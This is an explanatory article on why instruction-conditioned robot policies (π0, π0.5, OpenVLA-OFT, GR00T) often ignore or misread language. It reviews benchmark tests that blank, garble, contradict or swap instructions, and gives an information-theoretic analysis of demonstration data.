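# Language grounding failures in instruction-conditioned robot policies

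## How a robot policy receives an instruction, and what it means to follow one

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. For example, it turns the sentence "put the bowl on the plate" and the camera images into movements of an arm and gripper. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a review of the field, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for systems that generate the motor commands themselves, which excludes language models that choose from a set of ready-made skills.

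Most VLAs begin as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Google's RT-2 set this pattern in 2023. The hope was that the robot would inherit the VLM's knowledge of words, so that a model that can point out a stove in a photograph could also steer an arm towards one. This ability is called language grounding: linking the words of an instruction to the right objects, places and actions in the present scene, so that the words determine what the robot does. Many VLAs are bad at it. They carry out whatever task the scene suggests, or reach for the spot where an object stood during training, and the instruction affects their behaviour less than the person giving it would expect.

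### One control step

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence, and its control step is typical. At each step the network receives two or three camera images, the instruction, and the current angles of the robot's joints. An encoder cuts each image into patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that fills one slot of the network's input. The words of the instruction become tokens in the same format. Images take up most of the slots, since a single camera view can fill 256 of them and an instruction usually fills a few dozen.

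All these tokens pass through the backbone, the pretrained VLM inside the policy. Each of its layers uses attention, which updates a token by mixing in information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. This lets the token for the image patch that shows the bowl include information from the word "bowl" in the instruction.

A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the movements. In π0 it has 300 million parameters, against 3 billion in the backbone. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds, by a method that goes by the name of flow matching. Each round shifts the current draft a little in a direction *v* that the network predicts:

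$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here *A* is the draft, *o* stands for the images, instruction and joint angles, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished movements), and δ is 0.1. The result is an action chunk of 50 movements, or about one second of motion for a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats with the same instruction.

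The starting noise is independent of the instruction, so the words can affect the arm only through *v*. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which this happens in π0.5, the successor to π0. Image tokens can take up information from the instruction, which the action expert's tokens then draw on. The action tokens can also attend to the instruction directly. The route matters because information from a word can be tied to a position in the current image when it passes through the image tokens, but need not be when it reaches the action tokens directly.

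The words of an instruction also matter more at some steps than at others. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) gives the example of a two-armed robot that has to scoop a certain ingredient into a bowl. The robot fetches the bowl and grasps the spoon in the same way whether the ingredient is raisins or pretzels. The instruction becomes critical only once the robot holds the spoon and has to choose a container.

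Besides π0, three policies recur throughout the research:

- OpenVLA-OFT is the model Kim, Finn and Liang built at Stanford by adapting the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA. It skips the gradual refinement from noise and outputs a whole chunk, eight movements long in simulation, in one pass.
- π0.5, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, introduced for household robots, adds co-training: it learns from image-and-text data together with robot demonstrations. In its original form it first generates a short subtask in words ("pick up the plate") and then bases its movements on that subtask.
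- GR00T is NVIDIA's family of VLAs for humanoid robots. The first version, which the company described in *GR00T N1* (2025), joins a VLM to a separate action network that produces 16 movements at a time. NVIDIA (2026) released the 3-billion-parameter N1.7 in April 2026.

### From demonstrations to a policy

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. Human operators steer a robot by remote control through a task, and the recording, with a sentence that names the task, becomes a demonstration. Black and colleagues write the usual training objective, in their account of π0.5, as

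$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)\sim \mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the demonstrated movements *a* as probable as possible, given the observation *o* and the instruction ℓ, averaged over the dataset *D*. Individual policies use other formulas (OpenVLA-OFT minimises the average gap between predicted and demonstrated movements), but all of them reward closeness to what the operator did. No term measures whether the instruction affected the prediction. If the picture alone is enough to predict the operator's next movement, a network can score well without using the instruction.

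Once the VLM is trained, training the policy usually takes two more stages. In pretraining, the policy trains on a large, varied set of robot data. For π0, this was over 10,000 hours, mostly from seven robot configurations performing 68 broad tasks, with public datasets making up 9.1% of the mixture. Fine-tuning then adapts the policy to one robot and a small set of tasks. π0 needed 5 hours of data for the simplest of these and 100 or more for the hardest. OpenVLA was pretrained on about a million demonstrations, but Kim, Finn and Liang fine-tuned it on only 500 at a time. Robot data is expensive to collect, so developers also look for substitutes. GR00T N1.7, for example, learned from 20,854 hours of first-person video that people recorded while working with their hands.

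Most language experiments use fine-tuned policies, whose behaviour reflects both the small fine-tuning dataset and all earlier training. A word that the VLM handled well before fine-tuning may have been used in only one way in those 500 demonstrations.

### The benchmarks

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulated benchmark that much of this research relies on. It was designed to study robots that learn one task after another, and later became a standard test for VLAs. Human experts recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by controlling the robot remotely. The simulator counts a trial as a success if certain conditions hold at the end, such as the bowl being on the plate. Researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each.

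| Suite | What differs between the ten tasks | Does the scene give the task away? |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate, and the layout around them | Nearly |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object to pick up and put in the basket | Nearly |
| LIBERO-Goal | Only the goal; the objects and their positions stay the same | No |
| LIBERO-Long | Longer tasks with several stages, in varied scenes | Nearly |

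In LIBERO-Goal, unlike the other LIBERO suites, a policy has to use the instruction to tell which task to do, a difference that is easy to miss in a table of averages. For example, "turn on the stove", "put the bowl on the stove" and "push the plate to the front of the stove" all begin from the same image. In the other suites, the first image is nearly enough to identify the task, and some policies keep most of their success there when researchers delete the instruction.

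Even LIBERO-Goal requires little language understanding. The standard test repeats the training instructions word for word, so a policy can treat each one as a label for one of ten tasks. Results from Liu and colleagues suggested this in 2023: their policies did no better with encodings of full task descriptions than with encodings of bare task IDs. Those policies were small networks that predate current VLAs, so the finding is better evidence about the benchmark than about current policies. It still means that a headline score like OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% average across the four suites is weak evidence of language grounding.

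BridgeData V2 is a collection of over 50,000 demonstrations on a real single-arm robot. Earlier mentions of "Bridge" in a training mixture usually refer to this dataset. SimplerEnv is a set of simulated scenes that imitate real-robot set-ups, including Bridge's, so that researchers can test policies trained on real data without running a robot.

### Three tests of following an instruction

What would count as following an instruction, then, if completing a familiar task does not? Three requirements cover most of what researchers measure.

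- The meaning test: when the instruction asks for something else in the same scene, the behaviour changes to match.
- The wording test: when only the phrasing changes and the request stays the same, the behaviour stays the same.
- The location test: when the named object or place has moved, the robot goes to where it is now.

A policy can fail any one of these and pass the other two. For example, a table might have a bowl on the left, a plate in the middle and a stove on the right, with all three in the same positions throughout training.

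A policy that always puts the bowl on the plate, even when asked to turn on the stove, fails the meaning test. It is using a scene shortcut, which means doing the task that training associated with the scene, whatever the instruction asks. Yet it passes the wording test, since no choice of words affects what it does. If it finds the bowl by sight, it also passes the location test when the bowl moves and the instruction is the familiar one. A good result on rewordings is therefore no evidence that a policy follows instructions until it has passed the meaning test. To run that test, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, use counterfactual instructions, which ask for a feasible task in a familiar scene, but not the task trained there.

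Another policy turns on the stove when the instruction is "turn on the stove", moves the bowl when the instruction is about the bowl, and finds both wherever they are placed. It fails only the wording test, reaching for the bowl when "stove" is replaced with "cooktop". *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,092 such rewordings of the LIBERO-Goal instructions, from plain synonyms to hints like "The stove is still off". The scene stays the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the words.

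The last case is the hardest to notice. The policy responds correctly when the instruction switches between the bowl and the stove, and it handles the synonyms "container" and "cooktop". But if the bowl and the plate swap places and the policy is asked for the bowl, it moves the gripper to the left side of the table, where the bowl used to be, and closes it on the plate. The policy uses the instruction, but only to recall a location from training. This is an instruction shortcut, and only moving the object reveals it. Zhang and colleagues test for it in simulation by swapping the requested object with another and recording where the gripper first closes.

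Real policies are less clear-cut than these three and often fail more than one test at once. Separating the failures is still useful because a remedy for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Giving the instruction more influence over the robot's actions would help the policy that always moves the bowl to the plate, but it could reinforce the error of the policy that has memorized where the bowl used to be.

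### Grounding failures and motor failures

A robot can also interpret an instruction correctly but fail to carry it out. If a robot told to pick up a bowl reaches for it and the bowl slips out of the gripper, that is a motor failure, whereas reaching for a plate instead is a grounding failure. Success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the instructed task, does not distinguish between the two.

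To distinguish failures to identify the object from failures to complete the task, Fang and colleagues also report a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. On counterfactual instructions in simulated LIBERO-Spatial scenes, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and completed the task in 34.4%. Using success rate alone would understate how often π0 identified the right object by about half.

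Grounding rate has limitations too, because it only requires the policy to touch the right object. In the same experiment, π0 also touched the object from the original training task in 37.1% of trials. That figure and π0's grounding rate add up to more than 100%, so the gripper must have touched both objects in some trials. A policy that picks at random among three objects will touch the right one a third of the time. Grounding rate also doesn't measure whether the policy follows the rest of the instruction. When Fang and colleagues gave a real robot arm different destinations for the same cup, π0.5 often found the cup but sometimes put it in the wrong place. Under the definition of grounding rate, this grounding failure counts as a success.

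Other groups define instruction following differently. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on real mobile robots in mock homes and report two measures. The "language following rate" is how often the robot selects the object named in the command, while the success rate also requires it to put the object in the correct drawer or sink. The first gripper closure, used by Zhang and colleagues, is a stricter criterion than contact, because an arm that brushes past an object has not yet tried to grasp it.

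In the LIBERO-Para experiments, Kim and colleagues averaged the arm's whole path over each task's successful trials and measured how far each failed path strayed from that average, using a method that allows for differences in speed. They counted a failure as an execution error if its path stayed within the range of the successful trials, and as an error in identifying the task if it strayed further. Across seven model configurations, they classified between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures under reworded instructions as errors in identifying the task. For the standard π0.5, these errors occurred in 26.2% of all trials, and execution errors in 2.4%.

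These shares come from simulation, and the method suits LIBERO-Goal because the fixed scene leaves roughly one good path per task. It would also misclassify a very clumsy attempt at the right object as a misunderstanding. But such attempts would have to be very common to account for a ten-to-one split, so most of these arms probably started on the wrong task.

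## What happens when the instruction is removed or changed

The most direct way to find out whether a policy uses its instructions is to remove or change them and observe what the robot does. This kind of test predates VLAs. *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, included a baseline that received no language, to check for bias in the data. The baseline still met some goal conditions by interacting with objects familiar from training.

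Researchers now change VLA instructions in four ways: deleting them, replacing them with nonsense, editing them to contradict the scene, or swapping them for a different request that the robot could carry out. The last test is much stronger than the others because it is the only one that gives the robot a correct task different from its habitual one. A robot that follows the instruction will then move its arm to a different place than one that acts out of habit.

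### Deleting the instruction

When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) left the instruction blank in *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Object suite barely changed. They had tested ten models on simulated LIBERO tasks altered in seven ways, including changes to the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instructions. Rewriting the instructions did less damage than five of the other six changes. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, for example, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. They ran the blank-instruction test to find out whether the models understood language well, picked out a few keywords, or hardly used language at all.

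Fang and colleagues ran the same test on three policies. The table gives success rates in simulation (%), first with the normal instruction and then with a blank one.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.1 → 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 96.9 → 51.7 |
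| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 94.2 → 18.5 |

All three policies' success rates drop sharply on Goal, the suite whose ten tasks share one starting image. Without an instruction, a policy that always does the same thing will be right for one task in ten, and a policy that guesses will do no better on average. The maximum expected success rate is therefore about 10% for any policy, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 score almost exactly that.

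Other groups found the same collapse. Without the prompt, the small policy in *Let It Be Simple* (2026) succeeded in 8.8% of Goal trials, and π0.5 succeeded in 5.8% in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026). Grant, Zhao and Wang also compared models on LIBERO and MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark. When the instruction was missing or wrong, every model they tested on both benchmarks did at least twice as well on tasks with clear visual cues as on visually ambiguous ones. SmolVLA, a small policy, still had an 82.0% success rate on MetaWorld's easy tasks with no instruction.

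Fei and colleagues report a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, and suggest that long tasks depend more on guidance. This is hard to reconcile with how the Goal suite works and with everyone else's measurements, so their explanation is probably wrong.

On LIBERO, a policy needs almost nothing from an instruction except which of the known tasks to do. In *TurboVLA* (2026), removing language cut a policy's average on LIBERO from 97.6% to 68.5%, with the largest drop on Goal. Replacing each task's sentence with a learned ID number brought the average back to 96.6%, which fits the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues about task IDs.

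High success with a blank instruction shows that the policy could complete those tasks from the picture alone. A blank instruction can't conflict with the picture, so the test doesn't show what the policy would do if the two conflicted.

### Replacing it with nonsense

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a simulated robot arm's instruction to pick up the salad dressing and place it in a basket with strings such as "xxx". The arm still completed the task. In a related demonstration, the arm followed nearly the same path whether they garbled the instruction, moved the target object, replaced it with an unrelated one or removed it.

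The nonsense test covers a single example from the Object suite, where a blank instruction also barely lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate. Still, it illustrates why a good result on rewordings proves little about language grounding on its own. In most suites, the policies that Zhou and colleagues tested kept between 90% and 98% success when the instruction was reworded, but a policy can also succeed when the instruction is replaced with "xxx".

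Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested nonsense instructions more systematically by giving the policies random sentences unrelated to the task. π0.5 still had success rates of 66.4% on Spatial, 64.9% on Object and 78.6% on Long, but only 11.7% on Goal. These rates are close to its blank-instruction results, so π0.5 does not seem to treat an empty instruction as a special case, such as a request to do the usual thing. GR00T N1.7 scored between 52.8% and 59.6% outside Goal, and 4.0% on Goal.

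The pattern also appears outside LIBERO. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%, so about two thirds of its successes did not depend on a meaningful instruction.

### Contradicting the scene

A contradictory instruction looks almost normal but asks for something the scene makes impossible. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a benchmark of such instructions, ICBench, from 30 tasks in three LIBERO suites. They left each scene alone and made one of four edits to the instruction:

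- a false description of the object, such as "pick up the white bowl" when there is no white bowl
- a false description of the destination, such as "place it on the black plate"
- both false descriptions at once
- an impossible preposition, such as putting the wine bottle "under" the cabinet

The policy attempted each version of a task 50 times, and a run counted as a success if it completed the original task. The Linguistic Grounding Score is the success rate with the normal instruction minus the rate with the contradictory one, so a score near zero means the edit made little or no difference. The table gives the range of success rates (%) across the four edits, with the normal rate in brackets.

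| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 89.8–96.2 (96.8) | 90.2–98.2 (98.8) | 76.4–90.2 (95.8) |
| π0.5 | 96.2–97.8 (97.4) | 88.2–96.4 (98.4) | 90.4–94.2 (97.6) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.4–97.8 (97.6) | 96.2–99.8 (98.4) | 90.2–98.4 (98.0) |

In 31 of the 36 combinations of policy, suite and edit, the policy completed the original task at least 90% of the time. The highest Linguistic Grounding Score was 19.4, for π0 on the Goal suite with an impossible preposition. Some scores were slightly negative, as expected from chance if the edit had no effect.

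"Linguistic blindness", Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' term for this, goes too far. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds about 10% of the time with a blank instruction and over 90% of the time with a contradictory one. The scene is the same in both cases, so the policy must be getting the task from the words. The contradictory instructions change an adjective or a preposition but keep the correct nouns, and apparently the rest of the sentence is enough to pick out one of ten familiar tasks.

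The right response to a contradictory instruction is also somewhat unclear. ICBench counts completing the task as a failure, but a person who hears "pass me the white bowl" and sees only a black one might reasonably pass the black one. The policies also couldn't have learned to decline, because the LIBERO demonstrations only show tasks being done. Contradictions are a good test of whether one particular word matters, but they reveal little about whether the policy uses the sentence as a whole.

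### Asking for something else that is possible

The strongest test uses counterfactual instructions. Fei and colleagues ran it on the Object suite, for example by changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" with both items in view. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually continued with the original task. In one case the instruction was to fetch butter, but the arm fetched the alphabet soup.

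Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test in which OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 averaged 0% or 1% success on changed tasks in every suite, even though all the actions and objects came from the training set. But the researchers report only success rates, and they changed some of the objects in the scenes along with the instructions, so their results don't show why the policies failed.

Fang and colleagues designed their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to show what the arm does instead. It has 50 simulated tasks, and they ran each one 50 times per policy. A "faithful" score counts contact with the requested object, or completion of the requested task. A "biased" score counts the same things for the task that the policy learned in that scene. The results for π0.5 (%) are:

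| Suite | What the instruction asks for | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Touches old object | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | An object that was only background in training | 39.3 | 24.4 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| CF-Object | A different object | 11.4 | 5.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 |
| CF-Long | A task in several stages, with new targets | 51.6 | 15.8 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
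| CF-OOD | An object absent from fine-tuning | 20.7 | 6.9 | 74.0 | 69.6 |
| Average | | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

π0.5 touches the requested object in 30.8% of trials but completes the old training task in 60.9%. It performs the wrong task competently, which is the clearest evidence of a scene shortcut in simulation.

OpenVLA-OFT does worse, touching the requested object in 4.7% of trials and completing the old task in 78.6%. The figures for π0 are 28.8% and 45.0%. A fourth policy, X-VLA, touches the requested object in 37.3% of trials and completes the old task in 39.3%, but its results vary widely across suites. It completes 47.6% of the requested tasks on CF-Long and less than 5% in each of the other suites.

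Jiang and colleagues obtained similar results when they changed which object the instruction asked for in six-object LIBERO-Object scenes. All the requested objects appear in the training data. π0.5 completed the requested task in 11.5% of trials and the original task in 69.5%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 0.5% and 90.9%. To see whether a richer model of the scene would help, they also tested two policies that learn to predict future video frames as well as actions, but these completed the requested task in only 0.0% and 1.3% of trials.

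To test whether the old object draws the arm away, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions again. Average grounding across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. With the object gone, π0.5 completed 54.4% of the requested tasks, so lack of skill cannot explain all of its earlier failures.

The improvement is weaker evidence that the policies had started to follow the instruction, because removing the favourite object leaves fewer things to touch, and an arm that reached for whatever remained would also score higher. Running the policies with a blank instruction in the same reduced scenes would help distinguish the two explanations.

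A policy that passes a counterfactual test may still be using an instruction shortcut if the layout is the same as in training. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes policies that respond to both the instruction and the image but still choose the wrong action when objects move.

### Why a drop in success is hard to interpret

*LIBERO-Plus* concluded in its 2025 abstract that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". That can't be true in general, since a policy that ignored language completely would score about 10% on Goal, where these policies score well over 90%. The abstract of the conference version (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits the statement.

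Poor performance without an instruction does not prove that a policy understands language. Policies usually train with a sensible instruction in every example, so a blank instruction is unfamiliar input, which can make a neural network perform worse even if it never learned what the instructions mean.

The Object suite gives an idea of how large this effect is, because its instructions differ only in the name of the item to fetch. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the nouns with random ones, which leaves a normal-looking sentence with no information about the target, π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% normally. Its success fell to 64.9% with a random sentence. Fang and colleagues measured the same normal rate, and 56.6% with a blank instruction. None of the three inputs identifies the target, so all three should have lowered success equally if π0.5 used the instruction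 only to learn which item to fetch. Most of the drop with a blank instruction therefore seems to come from the strangeness of the input, and very little from the missing name.

The size of the drop also varies between studies. Grant, Zhao and Wang found that π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of Object trials without an instruction, 25 percentage points below the figure from Fang and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from Grant, Zhao and Wang's version of the policy, which scored 91.0% with normal instructions.

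π0 shows how misleading the blank test can be. Its average falls from 94.2% to 18.5%, by far the biggest drop of the three policies, which makes it look like the one that relies most on language. Yet on LIBERO-CF it touches the requested object slightly less often than π0.5 does, and it completes the old task far more often than the requested one. A policy can need an instruction in order to work properly and still not do what the instruction asks.

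A policy can also learn to follow a changed instruction. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on simulated scenes in which the image alone doesn't reveal the target, because each scene contains the target and five objects of other kinds, any of which the robot could pick up. They then kept 100 test scenes fixed and changed only the instruction. The arm reached the named object in 74% of scenes with the original instruction, and in 72% when the instruction named a different object in the same scene.

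The same policy, in the same scenes, also acted when it had no instruction. It reached some object in 100% of scenes and lifted one in 64%. It had learned to pick something up with or without an instruction, and to use the instruction, when there was one, to choose the object. Running only the blank test could therefore have led someone to conclude wrongly that the policy ignored language.

An instruction can also affect a policy's internal computation without changing what the robot does. Jiang and colleagues read out predicted movements from the inner layers of four policies and compared them under different instructions. Naming another object in the scene changed these predictions more than naming an absent object, even though the arm usually still went to the old target. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the requested object from the internal representations of π0.5 and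 GR00T N1.7, with nearly perfect accuracy. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifiers used the representations of the instruction's own tokens, which would be expected to contain information about the object's name.

Some tests avoid the problem of unfamiliar input. The best ones use a valid instruction whose words and objects the policy knows, and record which task the policy performs as well as whether it succeeds. Unfamiliar input that broke the policy would tend to make the arm fumble or wander, so if the arm neatly completes the old task, a scene shortcut is the better explanation.

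*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 21,350 simulated episodes of OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO. Each episode started from a fixed state, with the instruction for another task possible in the same scene. The experimenters degraded that instruction over six levels, from the original sentence down to gibberish and an empty string. The gradual steps make the results easier to interpret, because the first levels stay close to sentences the policy knows. The experimenters then checked the end of each episode against the goal conditions of every task. The policy ignored the instruction where the layout predicted the task, but on the Goal suite, with the original sentence and a clear image, it completed the instructed task 97% of the time.

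Swapping instructions within Goal avoids giving the policy unfamiliar input, but a policy can still pass this test by treating each sentence as a label for a task. The InstructMove experiment provides stronger evidence on this point because its test scenes use new layouts and new examples of each kind of object.

Another option is to train a second policy without any language, so that running without an instruction matches its training. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a vision-only policy scored 44.6% on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with instructions. This comparison measures how much of the task can be inferred from the scene, but not how much a policy trained with language uses the instruction.

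### On real robots

All the results above for blank and nonsense instructions come from simulation. The evidence from real robots is mostly about counterfactual instructions, which are a more informative test.

Jiang and colleagues kept six real scenes fixed, each with six objects, and asked for an object other than the usual one. π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of trials and the usual task in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%. Both models did about as badly as in simulation, so the scene shortcut is not caused by LIBERO's graphics or simplified physics.

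Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave contradictory instructions to π0 controlling a real Franka arm, a common research robot. They tested one task, placing a blue cube in an open drawer. They report that the arm often completed it despite the contradiction, but give no counts.

Fang and colleagues also used a Franka arm, and their results are more mixed. They deliberately trained π0.5 on lopsided data, with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and usually one of each alternative. The experiment shows what happens when one task dominates a scene, not how often robots with more balanced training would fail. They ran ten trials per instruction and moved the objects between trials.

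After training mainly on the Coke in a set of three drinks cans, the arm reached for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials when asked for Sprite or Fanta. After training mainly on the middle of three identical cups, it reached for the correct cup in only 5 of 20 trials when asked for the left or right one. In the other 15, it picked up the middle cup and never dropped it. Some failures were in grasping rather than grounding. When asked for a tube of Pringles, the arm reached for the tube in eight of ten trials but picked it up in only two.

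A policy can also start correctly and then follow the shortcut. In one scene, π0.5 had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, it stopped after the apple in two out of ten trials and went on to add the banana in the other eight.

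## Why learning from demonstrations lets a policy ignore language

The scene shortcut starts with how people record demonstrations. An operator usually sets up a scene, performs one task in it many times, and then sets up another scene for the next task. *LangForce* points out that in such data, a cabinet almost always appears with the instruction to open it, and a bottle with the instruction to pick it up. The instruction therefore adds almost no information beyond what the policy already gets from the image.

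Whether a policy learns to use language depends on whether similar images in its training data ever come with different instructions. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume that this is rare in most VLA datasets, so that for most frames only one instruction is likely. They blame an imbalance between the inputs, since each demonstration contains many camera frames and movements but only one sentence. That count alone can't be the problem, because LIBERO-Goal also has one sentence per demonstration, and policies trained on it do use their instructions.

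The assumption is more plausible for later frames than for the first ones. Once the gripper is closing on the stove's knob, the task can be identified from the image, even in a scene that allows ten.

### How much an instruction can add to an image

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The quantity that matters here is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains when the policy already has the image *v*:

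$$H(\ell \mid v) = -\sum_{v} p(v) \sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid v)\, \log_2 p(\ell \mid v)$$

The inner sum gives the uncertainty for one image, and the outer sum averages it over all images in the dataset. For a single scene with one fixed wording per task, the result is as follows.

| Demonstrations in the scene | Remaining uncertainty about the instruction (bits) |
|---|---|
| All show one task | 0 |
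| 95% show one task, 5% another | 0.29 |
| Half show one task, half another | 1 |
| Ten tasks, equally often | 3.32 |

Conditional mutual information, *I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*), is the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the movement *a* when the policy already has the image. It is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which the movement reduces uncertainty about the instruction:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a)$$

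The last term is an uncertainty about which sentence the operator had, and it can't be negative. Dropping it gives the bound:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

In other words, the instruction can't tell the policy more about the movement than the image leaves open about the instruction.

The bound matters because of how training scores a policy. The usual objective penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the demonstrated movement. The lowest average penalty that any policy can reach is *H*(*a* | *v*, ℓ) with both inputs and *H*(*a* | *v*) with the image alone. The difference between the two is the mutual information, so

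$$0 \le L_{\text{vision only}} - L_{\text{full}} = I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

where *L* is the lowest loss each kind of policy can reach. If the image nearly determines the instruction, a policy that never reads the instruction can fit the demonstrations nearly as well as one that does.

In the scene with the 95% and 5% split, if the two tasks need clearly different movements, the best vision-only policy gives the common task a probability of 95%. Its training loss is higher than that of a policy that uses the instruction by 0.07 bits on each demonstration of the common task and 4.3 bits on each demonstration of the rare one, or 0.29 bits on average. That difference is small in training, but a person who asks this robot for the rare task will get it one time in twenty.

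Averaging over frames further obscures how much the policy needs the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, the first image is compatible with all ten tasks, leaving 3.32 bits of uncertainty. If the task were obvious after the first tenth of each demonstration, the average over all frames would be only about 0.33 bits, close to the figure for the lopsided scene. Ignoring the instruction would then raise the average loss only slightly, but a vision-only policy would still choose the wrong task nine times out of ten, because the few frames in which it needs the instruction are the ones in which the arm commits to a task.

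The bound can also be far higher than the actual mutual information. Suppose a scene has only one task, and operators describe it in four different ways, equally often. The uncertainty about the sentence is two bits, but the movement is the same every time, so the mutual information is still zero. Varying only the wording therefore doesn't train a policy to use the instruction.

### Policies trained without any instruction

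In one of three pilot experiments for *LangForce*, Lian and colleagues trained the vision-only policy that nearly matched a full policy on simulated kitchen tasks. The policy joins a 4-billion-parameter VLM to a GR00T-style action network, and they trained it without instructions. The table compares its success rates (%) in simulation with those of the same design trained with instructions.

| Benchmark | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
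|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 kitchen tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |
| SimplerEnv | Almost 0 | 55.2 |

The LIBERO results fit the bound well. A policy without instructions, trained on all four suites at once, came close to the full policy wherever the scene identifies the task, but dropped to chance on Goal. It trailed the full policy by six to eight points on Spatial and Long, so the instruction still helped a little there.

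The near tie on RoboCasa is harder to interpret. Each policy had 1,200 trials, 50 on each of 24 tasks, and chance could plausibly produce a three-point gap with that many trials. Some individual tasks showed much larger gaps. Moving an object from a plate to a bowl succeeded in 60% of trials with instructions and 26% without, which suggests that the instruction mattered. But the vision-only policy did better on ten tasks, including putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing the cabinet, which succeeded in 46% of trials with instructions and 70% without. An instruction should not make a task that much harder, so the two training runs probably differed in more than their use of language. Both policies also failed more than half the time, and instructions cannot prevent physical errors such as dropping the object.

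The third experiment used more varied real-robot data from BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the dataset Google collected for its early robot policy RT-1. The vision-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable and take them as a sign that shortcuts exist even in varied data.

The gap may not be small, since the vision-only loss is about 60% higher. Both losses are average squared errors from flow matching, so they can't be converted into bits and compared with *H*(ℓ | *v*). It would be better to compare the gap with the loss of a policy that receives neither images nor instructions. If that loss were 1.0, a gap of 0.05 would be minor, but if it were 0.2, language would account for a large part of what the policy had learned. Even a small average gap could come from large errors when the arm chooses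 an object, because the instruction matters most in a few frames.

Lian and colleagues argue that the vision-only policy tested in SimplerEnv had relied on details such as lighting and background, which predicted the task in the training scenes but not in the simulator. That may well be true, but the policy trained with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials in the same simulated scenes, so it had apparently learned something from the instructions that images alone did not provide. The experiment shows that a shortcut was available in Bridge and Fractal, and gives some evidence that the policy trained with instructions did not rely on it completely.

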